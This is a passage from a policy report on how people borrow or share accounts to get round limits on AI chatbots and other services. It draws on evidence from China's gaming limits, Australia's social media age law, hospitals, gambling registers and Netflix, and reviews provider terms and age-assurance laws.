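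This is strong protection against theft. A criminal who copies a password or breaks into a member's email gets nowhere.

A login bound to a device does little to stop a member who wants to help a friend, because the member can lend the key or sign in and hand over the laptop. One of the keys that Yubico sells to OpenAI's customers stays plugged into the laptop for convenience, so anyone who borrows the computer also borrows the key. The shorter sessions help somewhat, since the friend has to come back more often. The risk to the member also helps somewhat, because OpenAI knows their legal name.

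Biometric Update distinguishes the ID check, which connects a person to an account once, from the passkey, which protects later logins. OpenAI partly links the two. Members who turn off the strict login settings, or no longer have a suitable key registered, can lose approval and then have to repeat the ID check. OpenAI could also withdraw approval and require a new check after other warning signs, such as a login from a new country with a newly registered key.

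The ID check has had failures too. OpenAI says it corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and asked those members to apply again. It does not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused the access.

#### Whether misuse fell

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company's checks and existing safeguards together "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm", though the company does not expect them to prevent all misuse. The claim is plausible, because an attacker now has to show a government document and risk a lawsuit, but the form gives no figures to support it, and the passkey rule is only a few months old.

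Individuals had to change how they signed in during September, while organisations followed a different process. OpenAI could therefore test the rule fairly well by comparing confirmed misuse in the two groups for six months before and after the change. If misuse fell among individuals and stayed the same among organisations, the passkeys would be the most likely reason. OpenAI should count misuse per active member, because some members will have left rather than buy a key.

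Small numbers would make the rule's effect hard to measure. Suppose OpenAI confirmed ten cases among individuals before the change and five afterwards. Even if the rule had no effect, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 15 per cent of the time. OpenAI would learn more by counting more frequent events, such as stolen accounts and logins that members report as not their own.

These events measure theft, and a fall in theft would be almost no evidence about lending. To measure lending, OpenAI could ask a random sample of members to take a selfie within a few minutes during a session, and compare it with their ID photograph. If 300 members took part and all of them matched, the share who had lent their access at that moment would probably be below 1 per cent. Members would have to agree to such checks when they join, and some would object. An occasional selfie seems reasonable,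 though, since they have already given OpenAI a government document to get access to tools that can break into computers.

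## What happened when other services limited accounts

AI companies have published little about how people respond when a limit on accounts becomes stricter. Outside AI, governments and companies have imposed such limits on millions of people at once, and researchers have measured the results. These events are called natural experiments because someone other than the researchers decides who faces the new rule and when. The two largest are China's limits on minors' gaming and Australia's minimum age for social media.

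### China's limits on minors' gaming

In November 2019 the Chinese government limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Game companies had to register players under their real identities and enforce the limits, so a child playing on a father's account had no limit, just as the son on the family tablet has no teen settings.

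Zendle, Flick and colleagues tested whether the 2019 rule worked in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2023). They used data from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and record how long people play. The data covered 7 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion player profiles, in the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after it. The researchers counted a profile as heavy if it logged more than four hours of play a day, six days a week.

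Heavy profiles rose from 0.77 per cent of the total before the rule to 0.88 per cent after it. The researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling of the odds would matter in practice, so they treated this as no meaningful change. Belgium, Poland and Sweden had larger rises over the same weeks. The team also followed 10,000 players and found no fall among them. After the stricter 2021 rule, heavy play rose again, from 0.44 to 0.59 per cent, and average play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week.

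Zendle and colleagues think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. But their data contain no ages, and most players are adults. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of the time spent on its games in September 2020. If minors were also 6.4 per cent of the heavy players in the Unity data, and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77 to about 0.72 per cent. The researchers could not have detected such a small fall, because the rate was over 50 per cent higher in some weeks before the rule than in others. The study is good evidence that heavy gaming did not fall across the population, but weak evidence about minors.

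Borrowed accounts could have caused some of the rise. Suppose a father plays three hours most evenings, and his daughter starts using his account for another hour and a half after the rule closes hers. Neither plays heavily, but the account now records four and a half hours a day and counts as heavy. Zendle and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not test it. They found that new installations fell from 1.40 billion to 1.30 billion, so children do not seem to have responded by opening many new accounts. That fits a move to relatives' accounts, but also children playing less, or ignoring the rule in games that never enforced it. Unity's data come mostly from small developers, which may have done less checking than Tencent.

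#### What families reported

Surveys of families show different results. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* uses a nationally representative survey to compare changes in gaming among minors with changes among people the 2021 rule did not cover. Minors' daily gaming time fell sharply, as did their overall internet use.

Niko Partners, a market research firm, surveyed 1,000 parents and 250 teenagers in 2022. GamesIndustry.biz's *Study finds Chinese youth playing less in wake of restrictions* (2022) reports that 77 per cent of minors were playing for fewer hours a week and 54 per cent kept to the permitted times. The South China Morning Post's *China's young video gamers deterred by Beijing's harsh rules, but loopholes remain* (2022) reports that the number of gamers aged 6 to 17 fell from 122 million to 83 million in two years, and that more than 80 per cent of parents had lent their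 children an identity document to get round the limits.

These figures need not conflict, because parents can lend their details without the child using them every day. In the leakage formula, s (access to a looser account) was above 80 per cent, while r (use of it to get round the limit) may have been much lower. Niko Partners' *China's three hour rule for young gamers, one year later* (2022) reports that 29 per cent of young gamers played for more than three hours a week. Even if all of them did so on a relative's account, r would be a little over a third. If r instead covers everyone who played outside the permitted times, it could be nearly 60 per cent. These are rough upper bounds, since parents and teenagers answered separately and some children had other ways to play.

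Children may also not have told interviewers the whole truth, particularly if they were playing on a parent's account. 半月谈's *游戏防沉迷进入“家庭攻坚”阶段* (2025), an article from a Chinese news magazine, cites an industry report that found 71 per cent of minors played for three hours a week or less in 2025. The games industry has an interest in reporting success. Still, the evidence as a whole most plausibly suggests that minors' gaming fell a lot even though account lending was widespread. The industry report also found that minors' attention was shifting to video and social media, so their total screen time did not fall as much as their gaming did.

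#### Face checks on adults' accounts

From July 2021, Tencent responded to account borrowing by asking for a face scan when someone played on an adult's account for a certain time late at night. If the player refused or failed the scan, Tencent applied the limits for minors. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) describes the checks as aimed at teenagers who used their parents' devices or identities, and reports that minors' share of play on Tencent's games had fallen to 0.7 per cent.

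This is about a ninth of the share in September 2020, but the face checks cannot be the only cause of the fall, because the government cut the permitted hours at almost the same time. The figure also depends on Tencent knowing who is a minor. If a child plays on a father's account and never triggers a check, Tencent counts those hours as the father's. Some of the fall could therefore be children's play that moved to adults' accounts without Tencent detecting it.

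A face check also does little if the parent is willing to take part. Zhao (2024) reports in *Parents help children dodge time limits on online games* that 58.5 per cent of 1,156 parents surveyed by a Beijing newspaper's think tank had given their children identity details for game registration. This was three years after Tencent introduced the late-night checks. The question covered any game, and the figure probably includes parents who had done it only once.

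Other children get in without a parent's knowledge. *谁解除了网络未成年人模式* (2025), a report in the Chongqing newspaper 重庆晨报, describes a nine-year-old who spent 4,769 yuan in a game that opened through a parent's payment account. The game never asked for a face scan. A scan would probably have stopped the child, because the parent had not agreed to let the child in.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

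Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, initially focused on ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties, and a child may still watch videos without signing in.

According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), social media companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. This figure does not measure how many children lost access, because one child can have several accounts, some of them unused.

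eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better measure. The regulator surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share with their own account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell much less, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

About 13 per cent of the children had an account before the law and none afterwards. Roughly three-quarters of that group still used the platforms. eSafety says children can browse without signing in or use the account of a parent, sibling or friend, but it did not measure these separately. Borrowed accounts may explain some of the gap between accounts and use. Much of it probably comes from YouTube, which people can watch without an account and which 74 per cent of the children had used.

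Most children who kept an account did not need to borrow one. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Another 18 per cent said the age check had wrongly passed them. About 12 per cent had got past it another way, such as by using another person's identity document, and 11 per cent had a parent's help. Children could give more than one reason.

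#### How many used someone else's account

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) asked adolescents about borrowing accounts. They recruited 436 adolescents before the law took effect and questioned 408 of them again about three months later. The table shows how those who still used restricted platforms got access. Participants could choose more than one answer.

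| Way in | Aged 12 to 13 (119 users) | Aged 14 to 15 (176 users) | Aged 16 and over (96 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | 54% | 68% | 94% |
| Someone else's account | 29% | 9% | 4% |
| Account with false details | 15% | 19% | 7% |

About one in six of the under-16s who still used the platforms (50 adolescents) did so through someone else's account. Even if none of them had any other way in, closing that route would have cut the share of under-16s using the platforms only from about 88 to 73 per cent. Borrowed accounts therefore explain only a small part of why the law had so little effect in its first three months.

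The figures do not show how much borrowing the law caused, because the researchers reported them only for the period after it began. Most of these platforms already had a minimum age of 13, so many 12-year-olds may have been using a parent's account for years. Borrowing was only five points higher among 14- and 15-year-olds, whom the law affected most directly, than among those aged 16 and over, and that gap could easily arise by chance.

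The researchers also tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing adolescents just under and just over 16, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be alike except that the law covers only one. The estimated gap in daily use was about five percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83. Only 87 adolescents were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included, so this comparison can neither confirm nor rule out a large effect. The researchers had designed the study to detect a drop from 90 to 45 per cent, which was very optimistic.

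The simple before-and-after figures are more informative. Daily social media use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. A modest effect is therefore quite possible, but the sample was small, two-thirds came from one state, and the researchers recruited partly through social media advertisements.

#### Later figures

Other surveys also found that most children kept their access. TechSpot reports a survey for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, in which 61 per cent of 12- to 15-year-olds who had accounts before the law could still use at least one. In June, AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reported a survey by the research company Pureprofile that found continued use among 78 per cent of under-16s. Only 31 per cent had ever had a face scan, and nearly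 half of those said they could pass as over 16, so face scans had correctly identified only about one child in six as too young.

The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports that Meta had closed off 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by 6 December 2026. HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year* adds that Meta made about half of those removals after July and credits better detection. eSafety is still investigating Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and parliament has doubled the maximum fine.

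If enforcement has improved this much, the survey figures from March may already be out of date, and borrowing may have grown. A child whose own account works has little reason to borrow a brother's, so the 9 per cent found among 14- and 15-year-olds is a poor guide to how many would borrow an account under a well-enforced limit. eSafety planned another survey for the end of 2026, as did Barnes and colleagues, and these could show whether borrowing rose as Meta closed accounts.

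In eSafety's survey, the share of children on social media whose parents did not know they used it rose from 23 to 33 per cent. If some of these children had moved to a friend's account, their parents might have found it harder to notice, because the child would have no account of their own to check.

Age checks can have a larger effect when a site applies them to every visitor. Barnes and colleagues contrast their results with research on British pornography websites, where visits fell by 30 to 50 per cent after age checks began. Subscriptions to VPNs, which make a visitor appear to be in another country, rose steeply at the same time, so some of the missing visits may have continued through them. Many of the people who stopped visiting may also have been adults who did not want to prove their age.

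### Shared passwords in hospitals

Hospitals give each member of staff a personal login to control who sees a patient's record and to find out later who opened it. Hassidim and colleagues (2017) surveyed 299 medical staff and students for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. Of these, 73.6 per cent had used a colleague's password. All 45 junior doctors in training had done so, compared with just over half of the nurses.

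This was a one-time survey of volunteers, so it cannot show what a new rule would change, and the percentages may not apply to other hospitals. The reasons staff gave for sharing are more useful. Some had no account of their own, and others had one without the permissions their work required. The researchers warned that strict rules about personal logins could lead to more sharing if hospitals did not fix these problems.

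A junior doctor who cannot open a test result is in much the same position as a pupil whose teen account refuses to help with anatomy homework. If the doctor borrows a colleague's login, the hospital's records become inaccurate, because they will show that the colleague opened the file.

### Gambling self-exclusion

In Great Britain, people with gambling problems can sign up to a national register called GAMSTOP, and every online gambling company with a British licence will then block them. The companies compare customers' details, such as name, date of birth and address, with the register. This check does not stop a registered husband from gambling on his wife's account, because she is not on the register.

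Sweden started a similar register in 2019. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) surveyed about 1,000 Swedish online gamblers and found that about 7 per cent had used it, of whom about 38 per cent had gambled anyway. Because that group had only about 70 people, the true share could be ten percentage points higher or lower. The 38 per cent also includes people who used gambling sites outside the register, so the share who used someone else's account may be much smaller.

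These gamblers had asked for the limit themselves, so a limit can fail even when its users agree with it. Someone can sincerely want to stop and still look for a way around the block days later. The most useful person to reach may be the one who might lend an account, since a wife who knows about the exclusion can change her password. Gambling companies also generally pay winnings only to the account holder, which is an obstacle to using someone else's account. A borrowed chatbot account has no such obstacle because the borrower gets the answer immediately.

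### Streaming between households

Netflix estimated in 2022 that more than 100 million households were using someone else's login. It tested charges for this in Latin America, then extended them to the United States and over 100 other countries in May 2023. Netflix used network addresses, device information and account activity to work out which devices belonged to the account holder's home. People outside the home had to open their own account unless the holder paid an extra fee for them, $7.99 a month in the United States.

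Netflix gained about 29.5 million subscribers in 2023, compared with about 9 million the year before. Some of the increase had causes other than the limits on password sharing, such as a cheaper plan with advertisements that started in November 2022. Some people who had been using another person's password left instead of paying. Kantar, a market research company, estimated that Netflix lost more than a million users in Spain in early 2023, most of them password borrowers.

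The company made it easier for borrowers to leave a shared account by letting them move their profile, with its viewing history and recommendations, to their own account. A chatbot company could do the same for conversations. If five people at a design studio share a login, one of them may keep using it partly because the shared history contains two years of useful work.

Netflix got more people to pay, but it did not try to stop members of the same household from sharing. A chatbot company that copied its method would not notice a child using their mother's account on her tablet at home, because the device and network would be the usual ones. The method could help detect friends in different cities who share an account, but it could also mistake one person who uses a chatbot at home, in an office and on trains for several people.

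### What seems to reduce borrowing

Some evidence supports checking people more than once, although none of it isolates the effect of repeat checks. In Australia, half of the children who kept accounts had never faced a check after the law began. In China, Tencent rechecked adults' accounts when their use looked suspicious, and minors' recorded share of play fell by almost nine-tenths, but stricter limits on playing hours took effect at the same time.

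Repeated checks mainly work by making it more tiresome to lend an account. If a child plays 20 times a month, a parent who must scan their face at every session has to help 20 times instead of once at registration. Many parents would lose patience, and some would notice for the first time how often the child plays. But adults who live alone would also have to scan their faces at every session, so Tencent's approach of checking only suspicious use is more sensible, although it will miss a child who plays at four in the afternoon.

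Cheap separate accounts reduce sharing when people share to save money or because they have no suitable account, as Netflix's subscriber figures and the hospital survey both suggest. They help much less when people borrow an account to avoid a limit. Chinese children could register in their own names, but those accounts had a one-hour limit, and many used a parent's instead. A free ChatGPT account would help the son on the family tablet if he uses his mother's only because it is already open, but not if he wants answers that are blocked on a teen account.

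Rules also work better if the people who could lend an account accept them. About 68 per cent of Australian parents supported the age limit at least somewhat, and few children who kept accounts said that a parent had helped. In China, more than half of parents had handed over their details. The surveys asked different questions, and Australian children rarely needed help, so these figures don't establish that Australian parents accepted their rule and Chinese parents did not. A parent can also support a rule in general and make an exception for a well-behaved child.

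Whether people accept a limit probably depends on how strict it is. One hour on three evenings a week is far stricter than the two hours a day that Meta agreed to in the United States. A parent is more likely to lend a login to a child who has run out of time after one hour than to one who has already had two. A provider that sets a stricter cap should expect more people to get around it, which will cancel some of the gain.

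### How well the comparison fits AI chatbots

A borrowed account is less useful on social media than on a chatbot. A girl who signs in to her mother's Instagram sees her mother's friends and cannot post as herself. In a game, she may lose the character she has spent months building. ChatGPT answers her questions just as well on her mother's account, and perhaps better if the mother pays for a subscription. The Australian borrowing rate may therefore underestimate borrowing on chatbots, even before allowing for weak enforcement. But the lack of privacy discourages borrowing, since a mother can read her daughter's questions on a shared account.

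Chatbot providers also have more evidence about who is using an account than game companies, which see only when and how well someone plays. A chatbot provider can read messages that mention a locker combination or a maths test next Thursday, and could use them to decide when to repeat a check, as Tencent did with late-night play. But ChatGPT did not ask for an age check during Common Sense Media's week-long test, so this advantage is still mostly theoretical.

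Access without an account is harder to deal with. Most Australian children who lost all their accounts kept using the platforms, and a child can also use several chatbots without signing in. Whether this counts as leakage depends on how the service treats signed-out visitors. A teenager who uses ChatGPT signed out still gets the cautious answers, but if a service treats signed-out visitors as adults, checks on accounts cannot stop teenagers from avoiding its limits by signing out. Signed-out use is a bigger problem for time limits, because a provider that does not know who its visitors are cannot easily add up their minutes.

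Restricting accounts on one service can also move people to another. After the Australian law began, the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent. eSafety found no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots, and Barnes and colleagues found that more adolescents reported a decrease in time spent with AI companions than an increase. Three months is a short time to judge the effect on AI use, and children's use of AI was growing quickly elsewhere. The Journal's *Despite new regulations, some 70% of children aged 8-12* reports that 55 per cent of 8- to 12-year-olds in a recent Irish survey used generative AI.

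The Chinese and Australian studies measured hours, accounts and visits. These measures suit quiet hours and minimum ages fairly well but are less useful for content limits. A rule that cuts a teenager's gaming from ten hours a week to five has achieved half its aim, but if a teenager has one distressing conversation on a parent's account instead of two, it is much harder to say how much harm the limit prevented.

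An AI company could avoid several weaknesses in these studies when it next tightens a limit. Barnes and colleagues had no earlier figure for borrowing, Zendle and colleagues had no data on ages, and eSafety did not separate borrowed accounts from signed-out use. The company could introduce the change in some regions three months before others, and pay an independent polling firm to ask the same children before and after whose account they used last. With 2,000 children in each group, a rise in borrowing from 10 to 15 per cent would be easy to detect. The company could then see whether the stricter limit had protected children or mostly moved them to their parents' logins.

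## Contracts and laws on who may use an account

A mother who lets her son use her ChatGPT account on the family tablet breaks her contract with OpenAI, even if she sits beside him. OpenAI tells customers that an account is for the person who created it, and that anyone else who needs its products should sign up separately. The account holder may use the account on several devices.

OpenAI gives three reasons not to share a login: it can expose personal and payment data, having several users "increases the risk of policy violations and misuse", and the service adapts to one person's habits. It gives no figures for the claim about misuse. Five people are more likely than one to include somebody who breaks a rule, but they might break just as many rules on five separate accounts. A better argument is that sharing makes misuse harder to trace and lets people escape limits meant for them.

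### What providers' terms require

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and, for Claude, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual customers. Both companies have separate contracts for organisations, including Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* for American schools.

| Contract | Who may use the account | Who answers for other people's use | What the provider can do |
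|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | The holder, aged 13 or over, with a parent's permission if under 18 | The holder | Suspend or close the account |
| Anthropic, individuals | The holder, aged 18 or over | The holder, who may also owe Anthropic its legal costs | Suspend access |
| OpenAI, businesses | One person for each end-user account | The customer | Suspend one person or the whole customer |
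| Anthropic, businesses | The customer and the people it serves | The customer | Suspend some or all access |
| Anthropic, schools | School employees | The school or teacher who signed | Suspend or end access |

Where a country sets a higher minimum age, that age applies instead. OpenAI makes no exception for young children supervised by a parent, so the American families who sat with a ten-year-old using ChatGPT broke its rules. Anthropic is stricter and does not let a 17-year-old use Claude even with a parent's permission.

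Google is more realistic about families in its general terms. They allow supervised use by children, for instance through Family Link, and a parent who allows a child to use Google's services is responsible for what the child does there. Google One also lets a customer share a paid plan with up to five relatives, who sign in with their own accounts. Relatives therefore don't need to share a login to avoid paying for a second subscription, and Google can still apply different settings to each person.

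### Who answers for another person's use

Because the holder is responsible for all activity, OpenAI can close the mother's account over what her son wrote. She can appeal to its support team. Her son never agreed to the contract, so OpenAI has no similar sanction against him, and he can carry on with another account. He might not know that his mother lost two years of saved conversations because of him.

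Europeans have somewhat better protection. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also apply in the UK and Switzerland, require the company to act "reasonably and objectively" when it suspends or closes an account. It must usually try to give notice before closing an account, so that the holder can export their data. The terms for other countries contain neither promise for active accounts. European customers can also go to their local courts, while most disputes with American customers go to arbitration unless the customer opts out in time.

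Anthropic asks individuals to cover its losses and legal costs if their breach of the terms leads to a claim. If the son used Claude to defame a classmate and the classmate's family sued Anthropic, the company could in principle ask the mother to pay. The clause applies only as far as the law permits, and a court might be reluctant to enforce it against a parent. OpenAI asks only businesses to cover such costs.

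OpenAI's business contract also allows more gradual sanctions. OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend an employee who breaks the rules, and can do so itself if the customer does not act promptly. It can also restrict the whole company. In the design studio where five people use Maria's seat, OpenAI could therefore deal with one person's misuse only if it could work out which of the five was responsible.

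The contract treats selling access as more serious than sharing it. A customer loses its usual protection against claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, if it sells or transfers a key or gets around a safety measure. If its staff share a login, it loses that protection only if it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. This distinction is sensible because a shared login mostly costs OpenAI a few subscriptions, while a sold key could give hundreds of strangers access.

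#### Whether providers enforce the ban on sharing

Providers have published much more about enforcement against resellers than against families. Anthropic has reported tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, but neither its terms nor OpenAI's say how many accounts were closed because a couple or an office shared one. A household that shares quietly is probably at little risk, although OpenAI reserves the right to enforce a rule even after ignoring earlier breaches.

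OpenAI's terms still limited each business account to one person in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *End User Accounts restricted to single user* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' terms. The record classes the clause as common and lists it for 265 of the 352 platforms covered. Companies in many industries want one payment per person, so such a clause is weak evidence that a provider treats sharing as a safety problem.

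Age limits are a partial exception. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables an account when it detects signs that the user is a minor. The holder can regain access by passing a check run by the outside company Yoti, using a selfie, an identity document or Yoti's app. On a shared account, the mother would pass the check and her son could then use the account again, as with OpenAI's selfie check.

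### How age laws treat a borrowed account

Laws on children's safety generally place duties on companies, not on parents or children. This makes sense, because few people want the state to fine a mother for lending her child a tablet. But it leaves a child on a borrowed account protected only if the law requires the company to notice that a child is using it.

#### Australia

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes, most of which took effect on 9 March 2026, require companies in eight parts of the online industry to prevent children from reaching pornography, high-impact violence, and material on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The codes concern what reaches a child, so the material is still unacceptable when the child uses a borrowed login. But companies comply mainly by checking ages, and a company that has checked a mother's age may reasonably believe it has complied, even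 if her child then uses her account.

Before the codes, age checks were very weak. For *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, the regulator eSafety questioned Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi about July to September 2025. All four relied on app store ratings or on users declaring their own age. When they found that an account belonged to an underage user, Chai did nothing, while the other three permanently banned or suspended the account.

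Chub AI has since withdrawn from Australia, Character.AI has introduced age checks, and Chai stopped offering free access on 8 March, the day before most of the codes began. Requiring payment is a poor substitute for an age check in a shared home, because a child can use a parent's paid subscription.

App stores had until 9 September to assess their duties, which include age checks for apps rated 18 and over. Apple announced such checks in February. The checks happen at download, so they stop a child from installing a companion app on their own phone but not from using one that a parent has installed on the family tablet.

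eSafety also surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026, and 5 per cent had at some time used an AI companion or assistant intended for adults. In a population of about 2.5 million children, that is roughly 125,000. The published figure does not distinguish children who used an adult's account from those who gave a false age.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services that let users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that this includes some chatbots, such as those that search several websites. A companion chatbot that only talks to one person at a time could fall outside the act, and the government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

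For services the act does cover, a company can conclude that children have no access only if it uses age verification or age estimation and, as a result, children are "not normally able" to get in. Because of the word "normally", a few children using a parent's login would probably not put a company in breach, but a company that knew borrowing was common would find it harder to rely on that wording. Companies therefore have a legal reason to avoid measuring how many children borrow accounts, unless Ofcom requires them to.

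#### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, according to *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning and AI Chatbot*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Customer service bots and some video game characters are exempt.

Some duties, such as having a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, protect everybody. Others apply only to users the company knows are minors. The company must remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

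The son on his mother's account gets the general protections, but the rest depend on what OpenAI "knows" about his age. If he never mentions it, the company can say that its records show a verified adult. If he writes that he is 13 and the chatbot tailors its answer to a 13-year-old, as ChatGPT did in Common Sense Media's tests, a lawyer could argue that the company knew. A court would have to decide whether the company knows something because its filter has processed it. The law can therefore be applied to shared accounts to some extent, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

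#### Age signals from a device

From 1 January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, moves the question of age from each app to the device. When someone sets up a phone, tablet or computer, the company behind its operating system must ask for the age of the person who will use it. When someone then downloads and opens an app, the app requests a signal that gives one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.

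Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, another law firm's guide, notes that the operating system company relies entirely on what the account holder enters, which nobody checks. But the law treats an app developer that receives a signal as knowing the user's age bracket. The developer must follow the signal unless it has clear and convincing information of its own that the signal is wrong. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

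A shared device is the obvious difficulty. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in October 2025, he asked lawmakers to address accounts that families share across several devices, a problem that streaming and video game companies had raised. Lawmakers responded with AB 1856, which became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1856* (2026).

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) explains how the April draft handled shared devices. Each device has one age signal, which describes its primary user. The committee thought a child was unlikely to be the primary user of a device where several people have profiles under one account. The draft also let a developer rely on an age that a parent had entered for a child's profile within an app. The Motion Picture Association wanted to let streaming services use their own family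 profiles instead of the signal, but the bill's author preferred a rule that worked for every developer.

This is not much help for the family tablet. If the mother is the primary user, the tablet signals to ChatGPT that an adult is present whenever her son opens the app. The law would then support OpenAI's mistaken belief that he is an adult. A separate child's profile inside the app would fix this, but only if OpenAI offered one and the son used it.

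The family could instead register the son as the tablet's primary user. OpenAI would then receive a signal that the user is a child, but it would also have proof that the account belongs to his 43-year-old mother. If her passport check counts as clear and convincing information, the company could rely on it and give her son the adult settings. The safer reading is that a passport shows who owns the account, and the signal is better evidence of who is using the device.

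Device signals are more promising for a child who has their own phone. If the son signs in to his mother's account on a phone that his parents registered as his, the app can detect that the phone is his, which it could not tell from the login. OpenAI could then apply teen settings to that phone without changing the settings on his mother's devices. This protects children with their own phones better than those who share a family device, who are more likely to be poor.

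According to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1043, operating system companies, app stores and developers are also not liable under the act when the person using a device or app is not the one the signal describes. This is fair to a developer that received a wrong signal and had no other clue, but it also removes much of the reason for developers to check whether a device is borrowed.

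Websites are another gap, because the committee's amendments to the April draft extended the signal to browsers only for sites that another law already requires to check ages. A teenager who found the app restricted might open the same chatbot in a browser without sending a signal.

#### Other states and Congress

Other American states are passing chatbot laws quickly. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states this year. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and ten of those laws had provisions specifically for minors. So many bills focus on minors partly because the White House, which has discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws, exempted child safety.

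JCOTS sees little point in separate rules for AI companions, since people also seek emotional support from general chatbots. A law that covered only products sold as companions would not cover the son's late-night conversations with ChatGPT.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Their bill would have required every chatbot user to have an account, made companies verify each user's age and repeat the check periodically, and barred minors from AI companions. Repeat checks address the weakness of one-time verification, but a check every few months would mostly confirm that the mother still owns her account. Requiring an account would also end the signed-out use that some children and many cautious adults rely on. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

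### Customer identity rules for powerful models

Rules on children concern the user's age. For the most capable models, companies and governments increasingly want the kind of identity checks that banks call "know your customer".

Providers have adopted most of the checks themselves. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company may ask for a government document to confirm eligibility, and that it makes no exceptions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that individuals may have to show a physical photo ID and take a live selfie to use certain capabilities. Anthropic asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, and for the photo ID of the person who completes the form.

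In a company with 400 staff, 399 may never have shown Anthropic any proof of identity. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that a privacy policy change from 8 July 2026 lets Anthropic check the identity of people on its individual plans but does not apply to business subscriptions. Someone using Claude at home may therefore face a stricter check than someone using it through an employer. This is reasonable if employers know their staff, but not if the business customer is a registered company that resells access.

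Anthropic's business terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service, and forbid them to resell access without approval. Anthropic could therefore ask a suspicious customer to identify its users, and suspend the customer if it refused. But Anthropic has to suspect something before it asks, and a dishonest reseller can give a false answer. OpenAI's terms for trusted access go further by listing approved users.

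Governments have been slower to write general rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud computing companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, including the people who ultimately own them, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. This would go further than checking the person who fills in a form, but it would still identify a customer's owners and not the people who use the account. An engineer at a properly identified firm could lend a login without anybody breaking the identity rule.

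The US government intervened more directly in June 2026, when it blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Techzine reported. The article suggests that Anthropic's new identity checks may have been a way to restore access, although the company cited only safety and security. A limit on foreign users is especially hard to apply to a shared account, because staff in ten countries could use one company login and a single passport would identify only one of them.

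### The dispute over identity checks

Child-safety groups have good evidence that weak age checks fail. eSafety considers self-declared age at sign-up inadequate on its own, and its findings on the four companion services support this. Children Now and Elevate California, which campaign for children, backed AB 1856 because it extended the age signal to more of the internet. But this evidence is about children who lie about their age on their own accounts and doesn't cover those who borrow an adult's.

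Privacy advocates object that stronger checks spread sensitive documents across many companies. The committee in California accepted much of this argument, warning in its analysis that people may have to send documents to dozens of platforms, that many teenagers have no suitable document, and that age-estimation software collects a lot of data and is least reliable near the legal cut-off. Kelley Drye cites a breach at the chat service Discord as an example of what can happen when each site runs its own checks. In October 2025 Discord said the breach might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users.

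Some designs expose much less personal information. Reason Foundation's *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act*, from a libertarian think tank, considers the device signal an improvement because apps receive an age bracket and no document. It also warns that California could later combine the signal with more restrictive laws. LexBlog describes lawsuits arguing that another such law's parental consent requirement unconstitutionally restricts speech.

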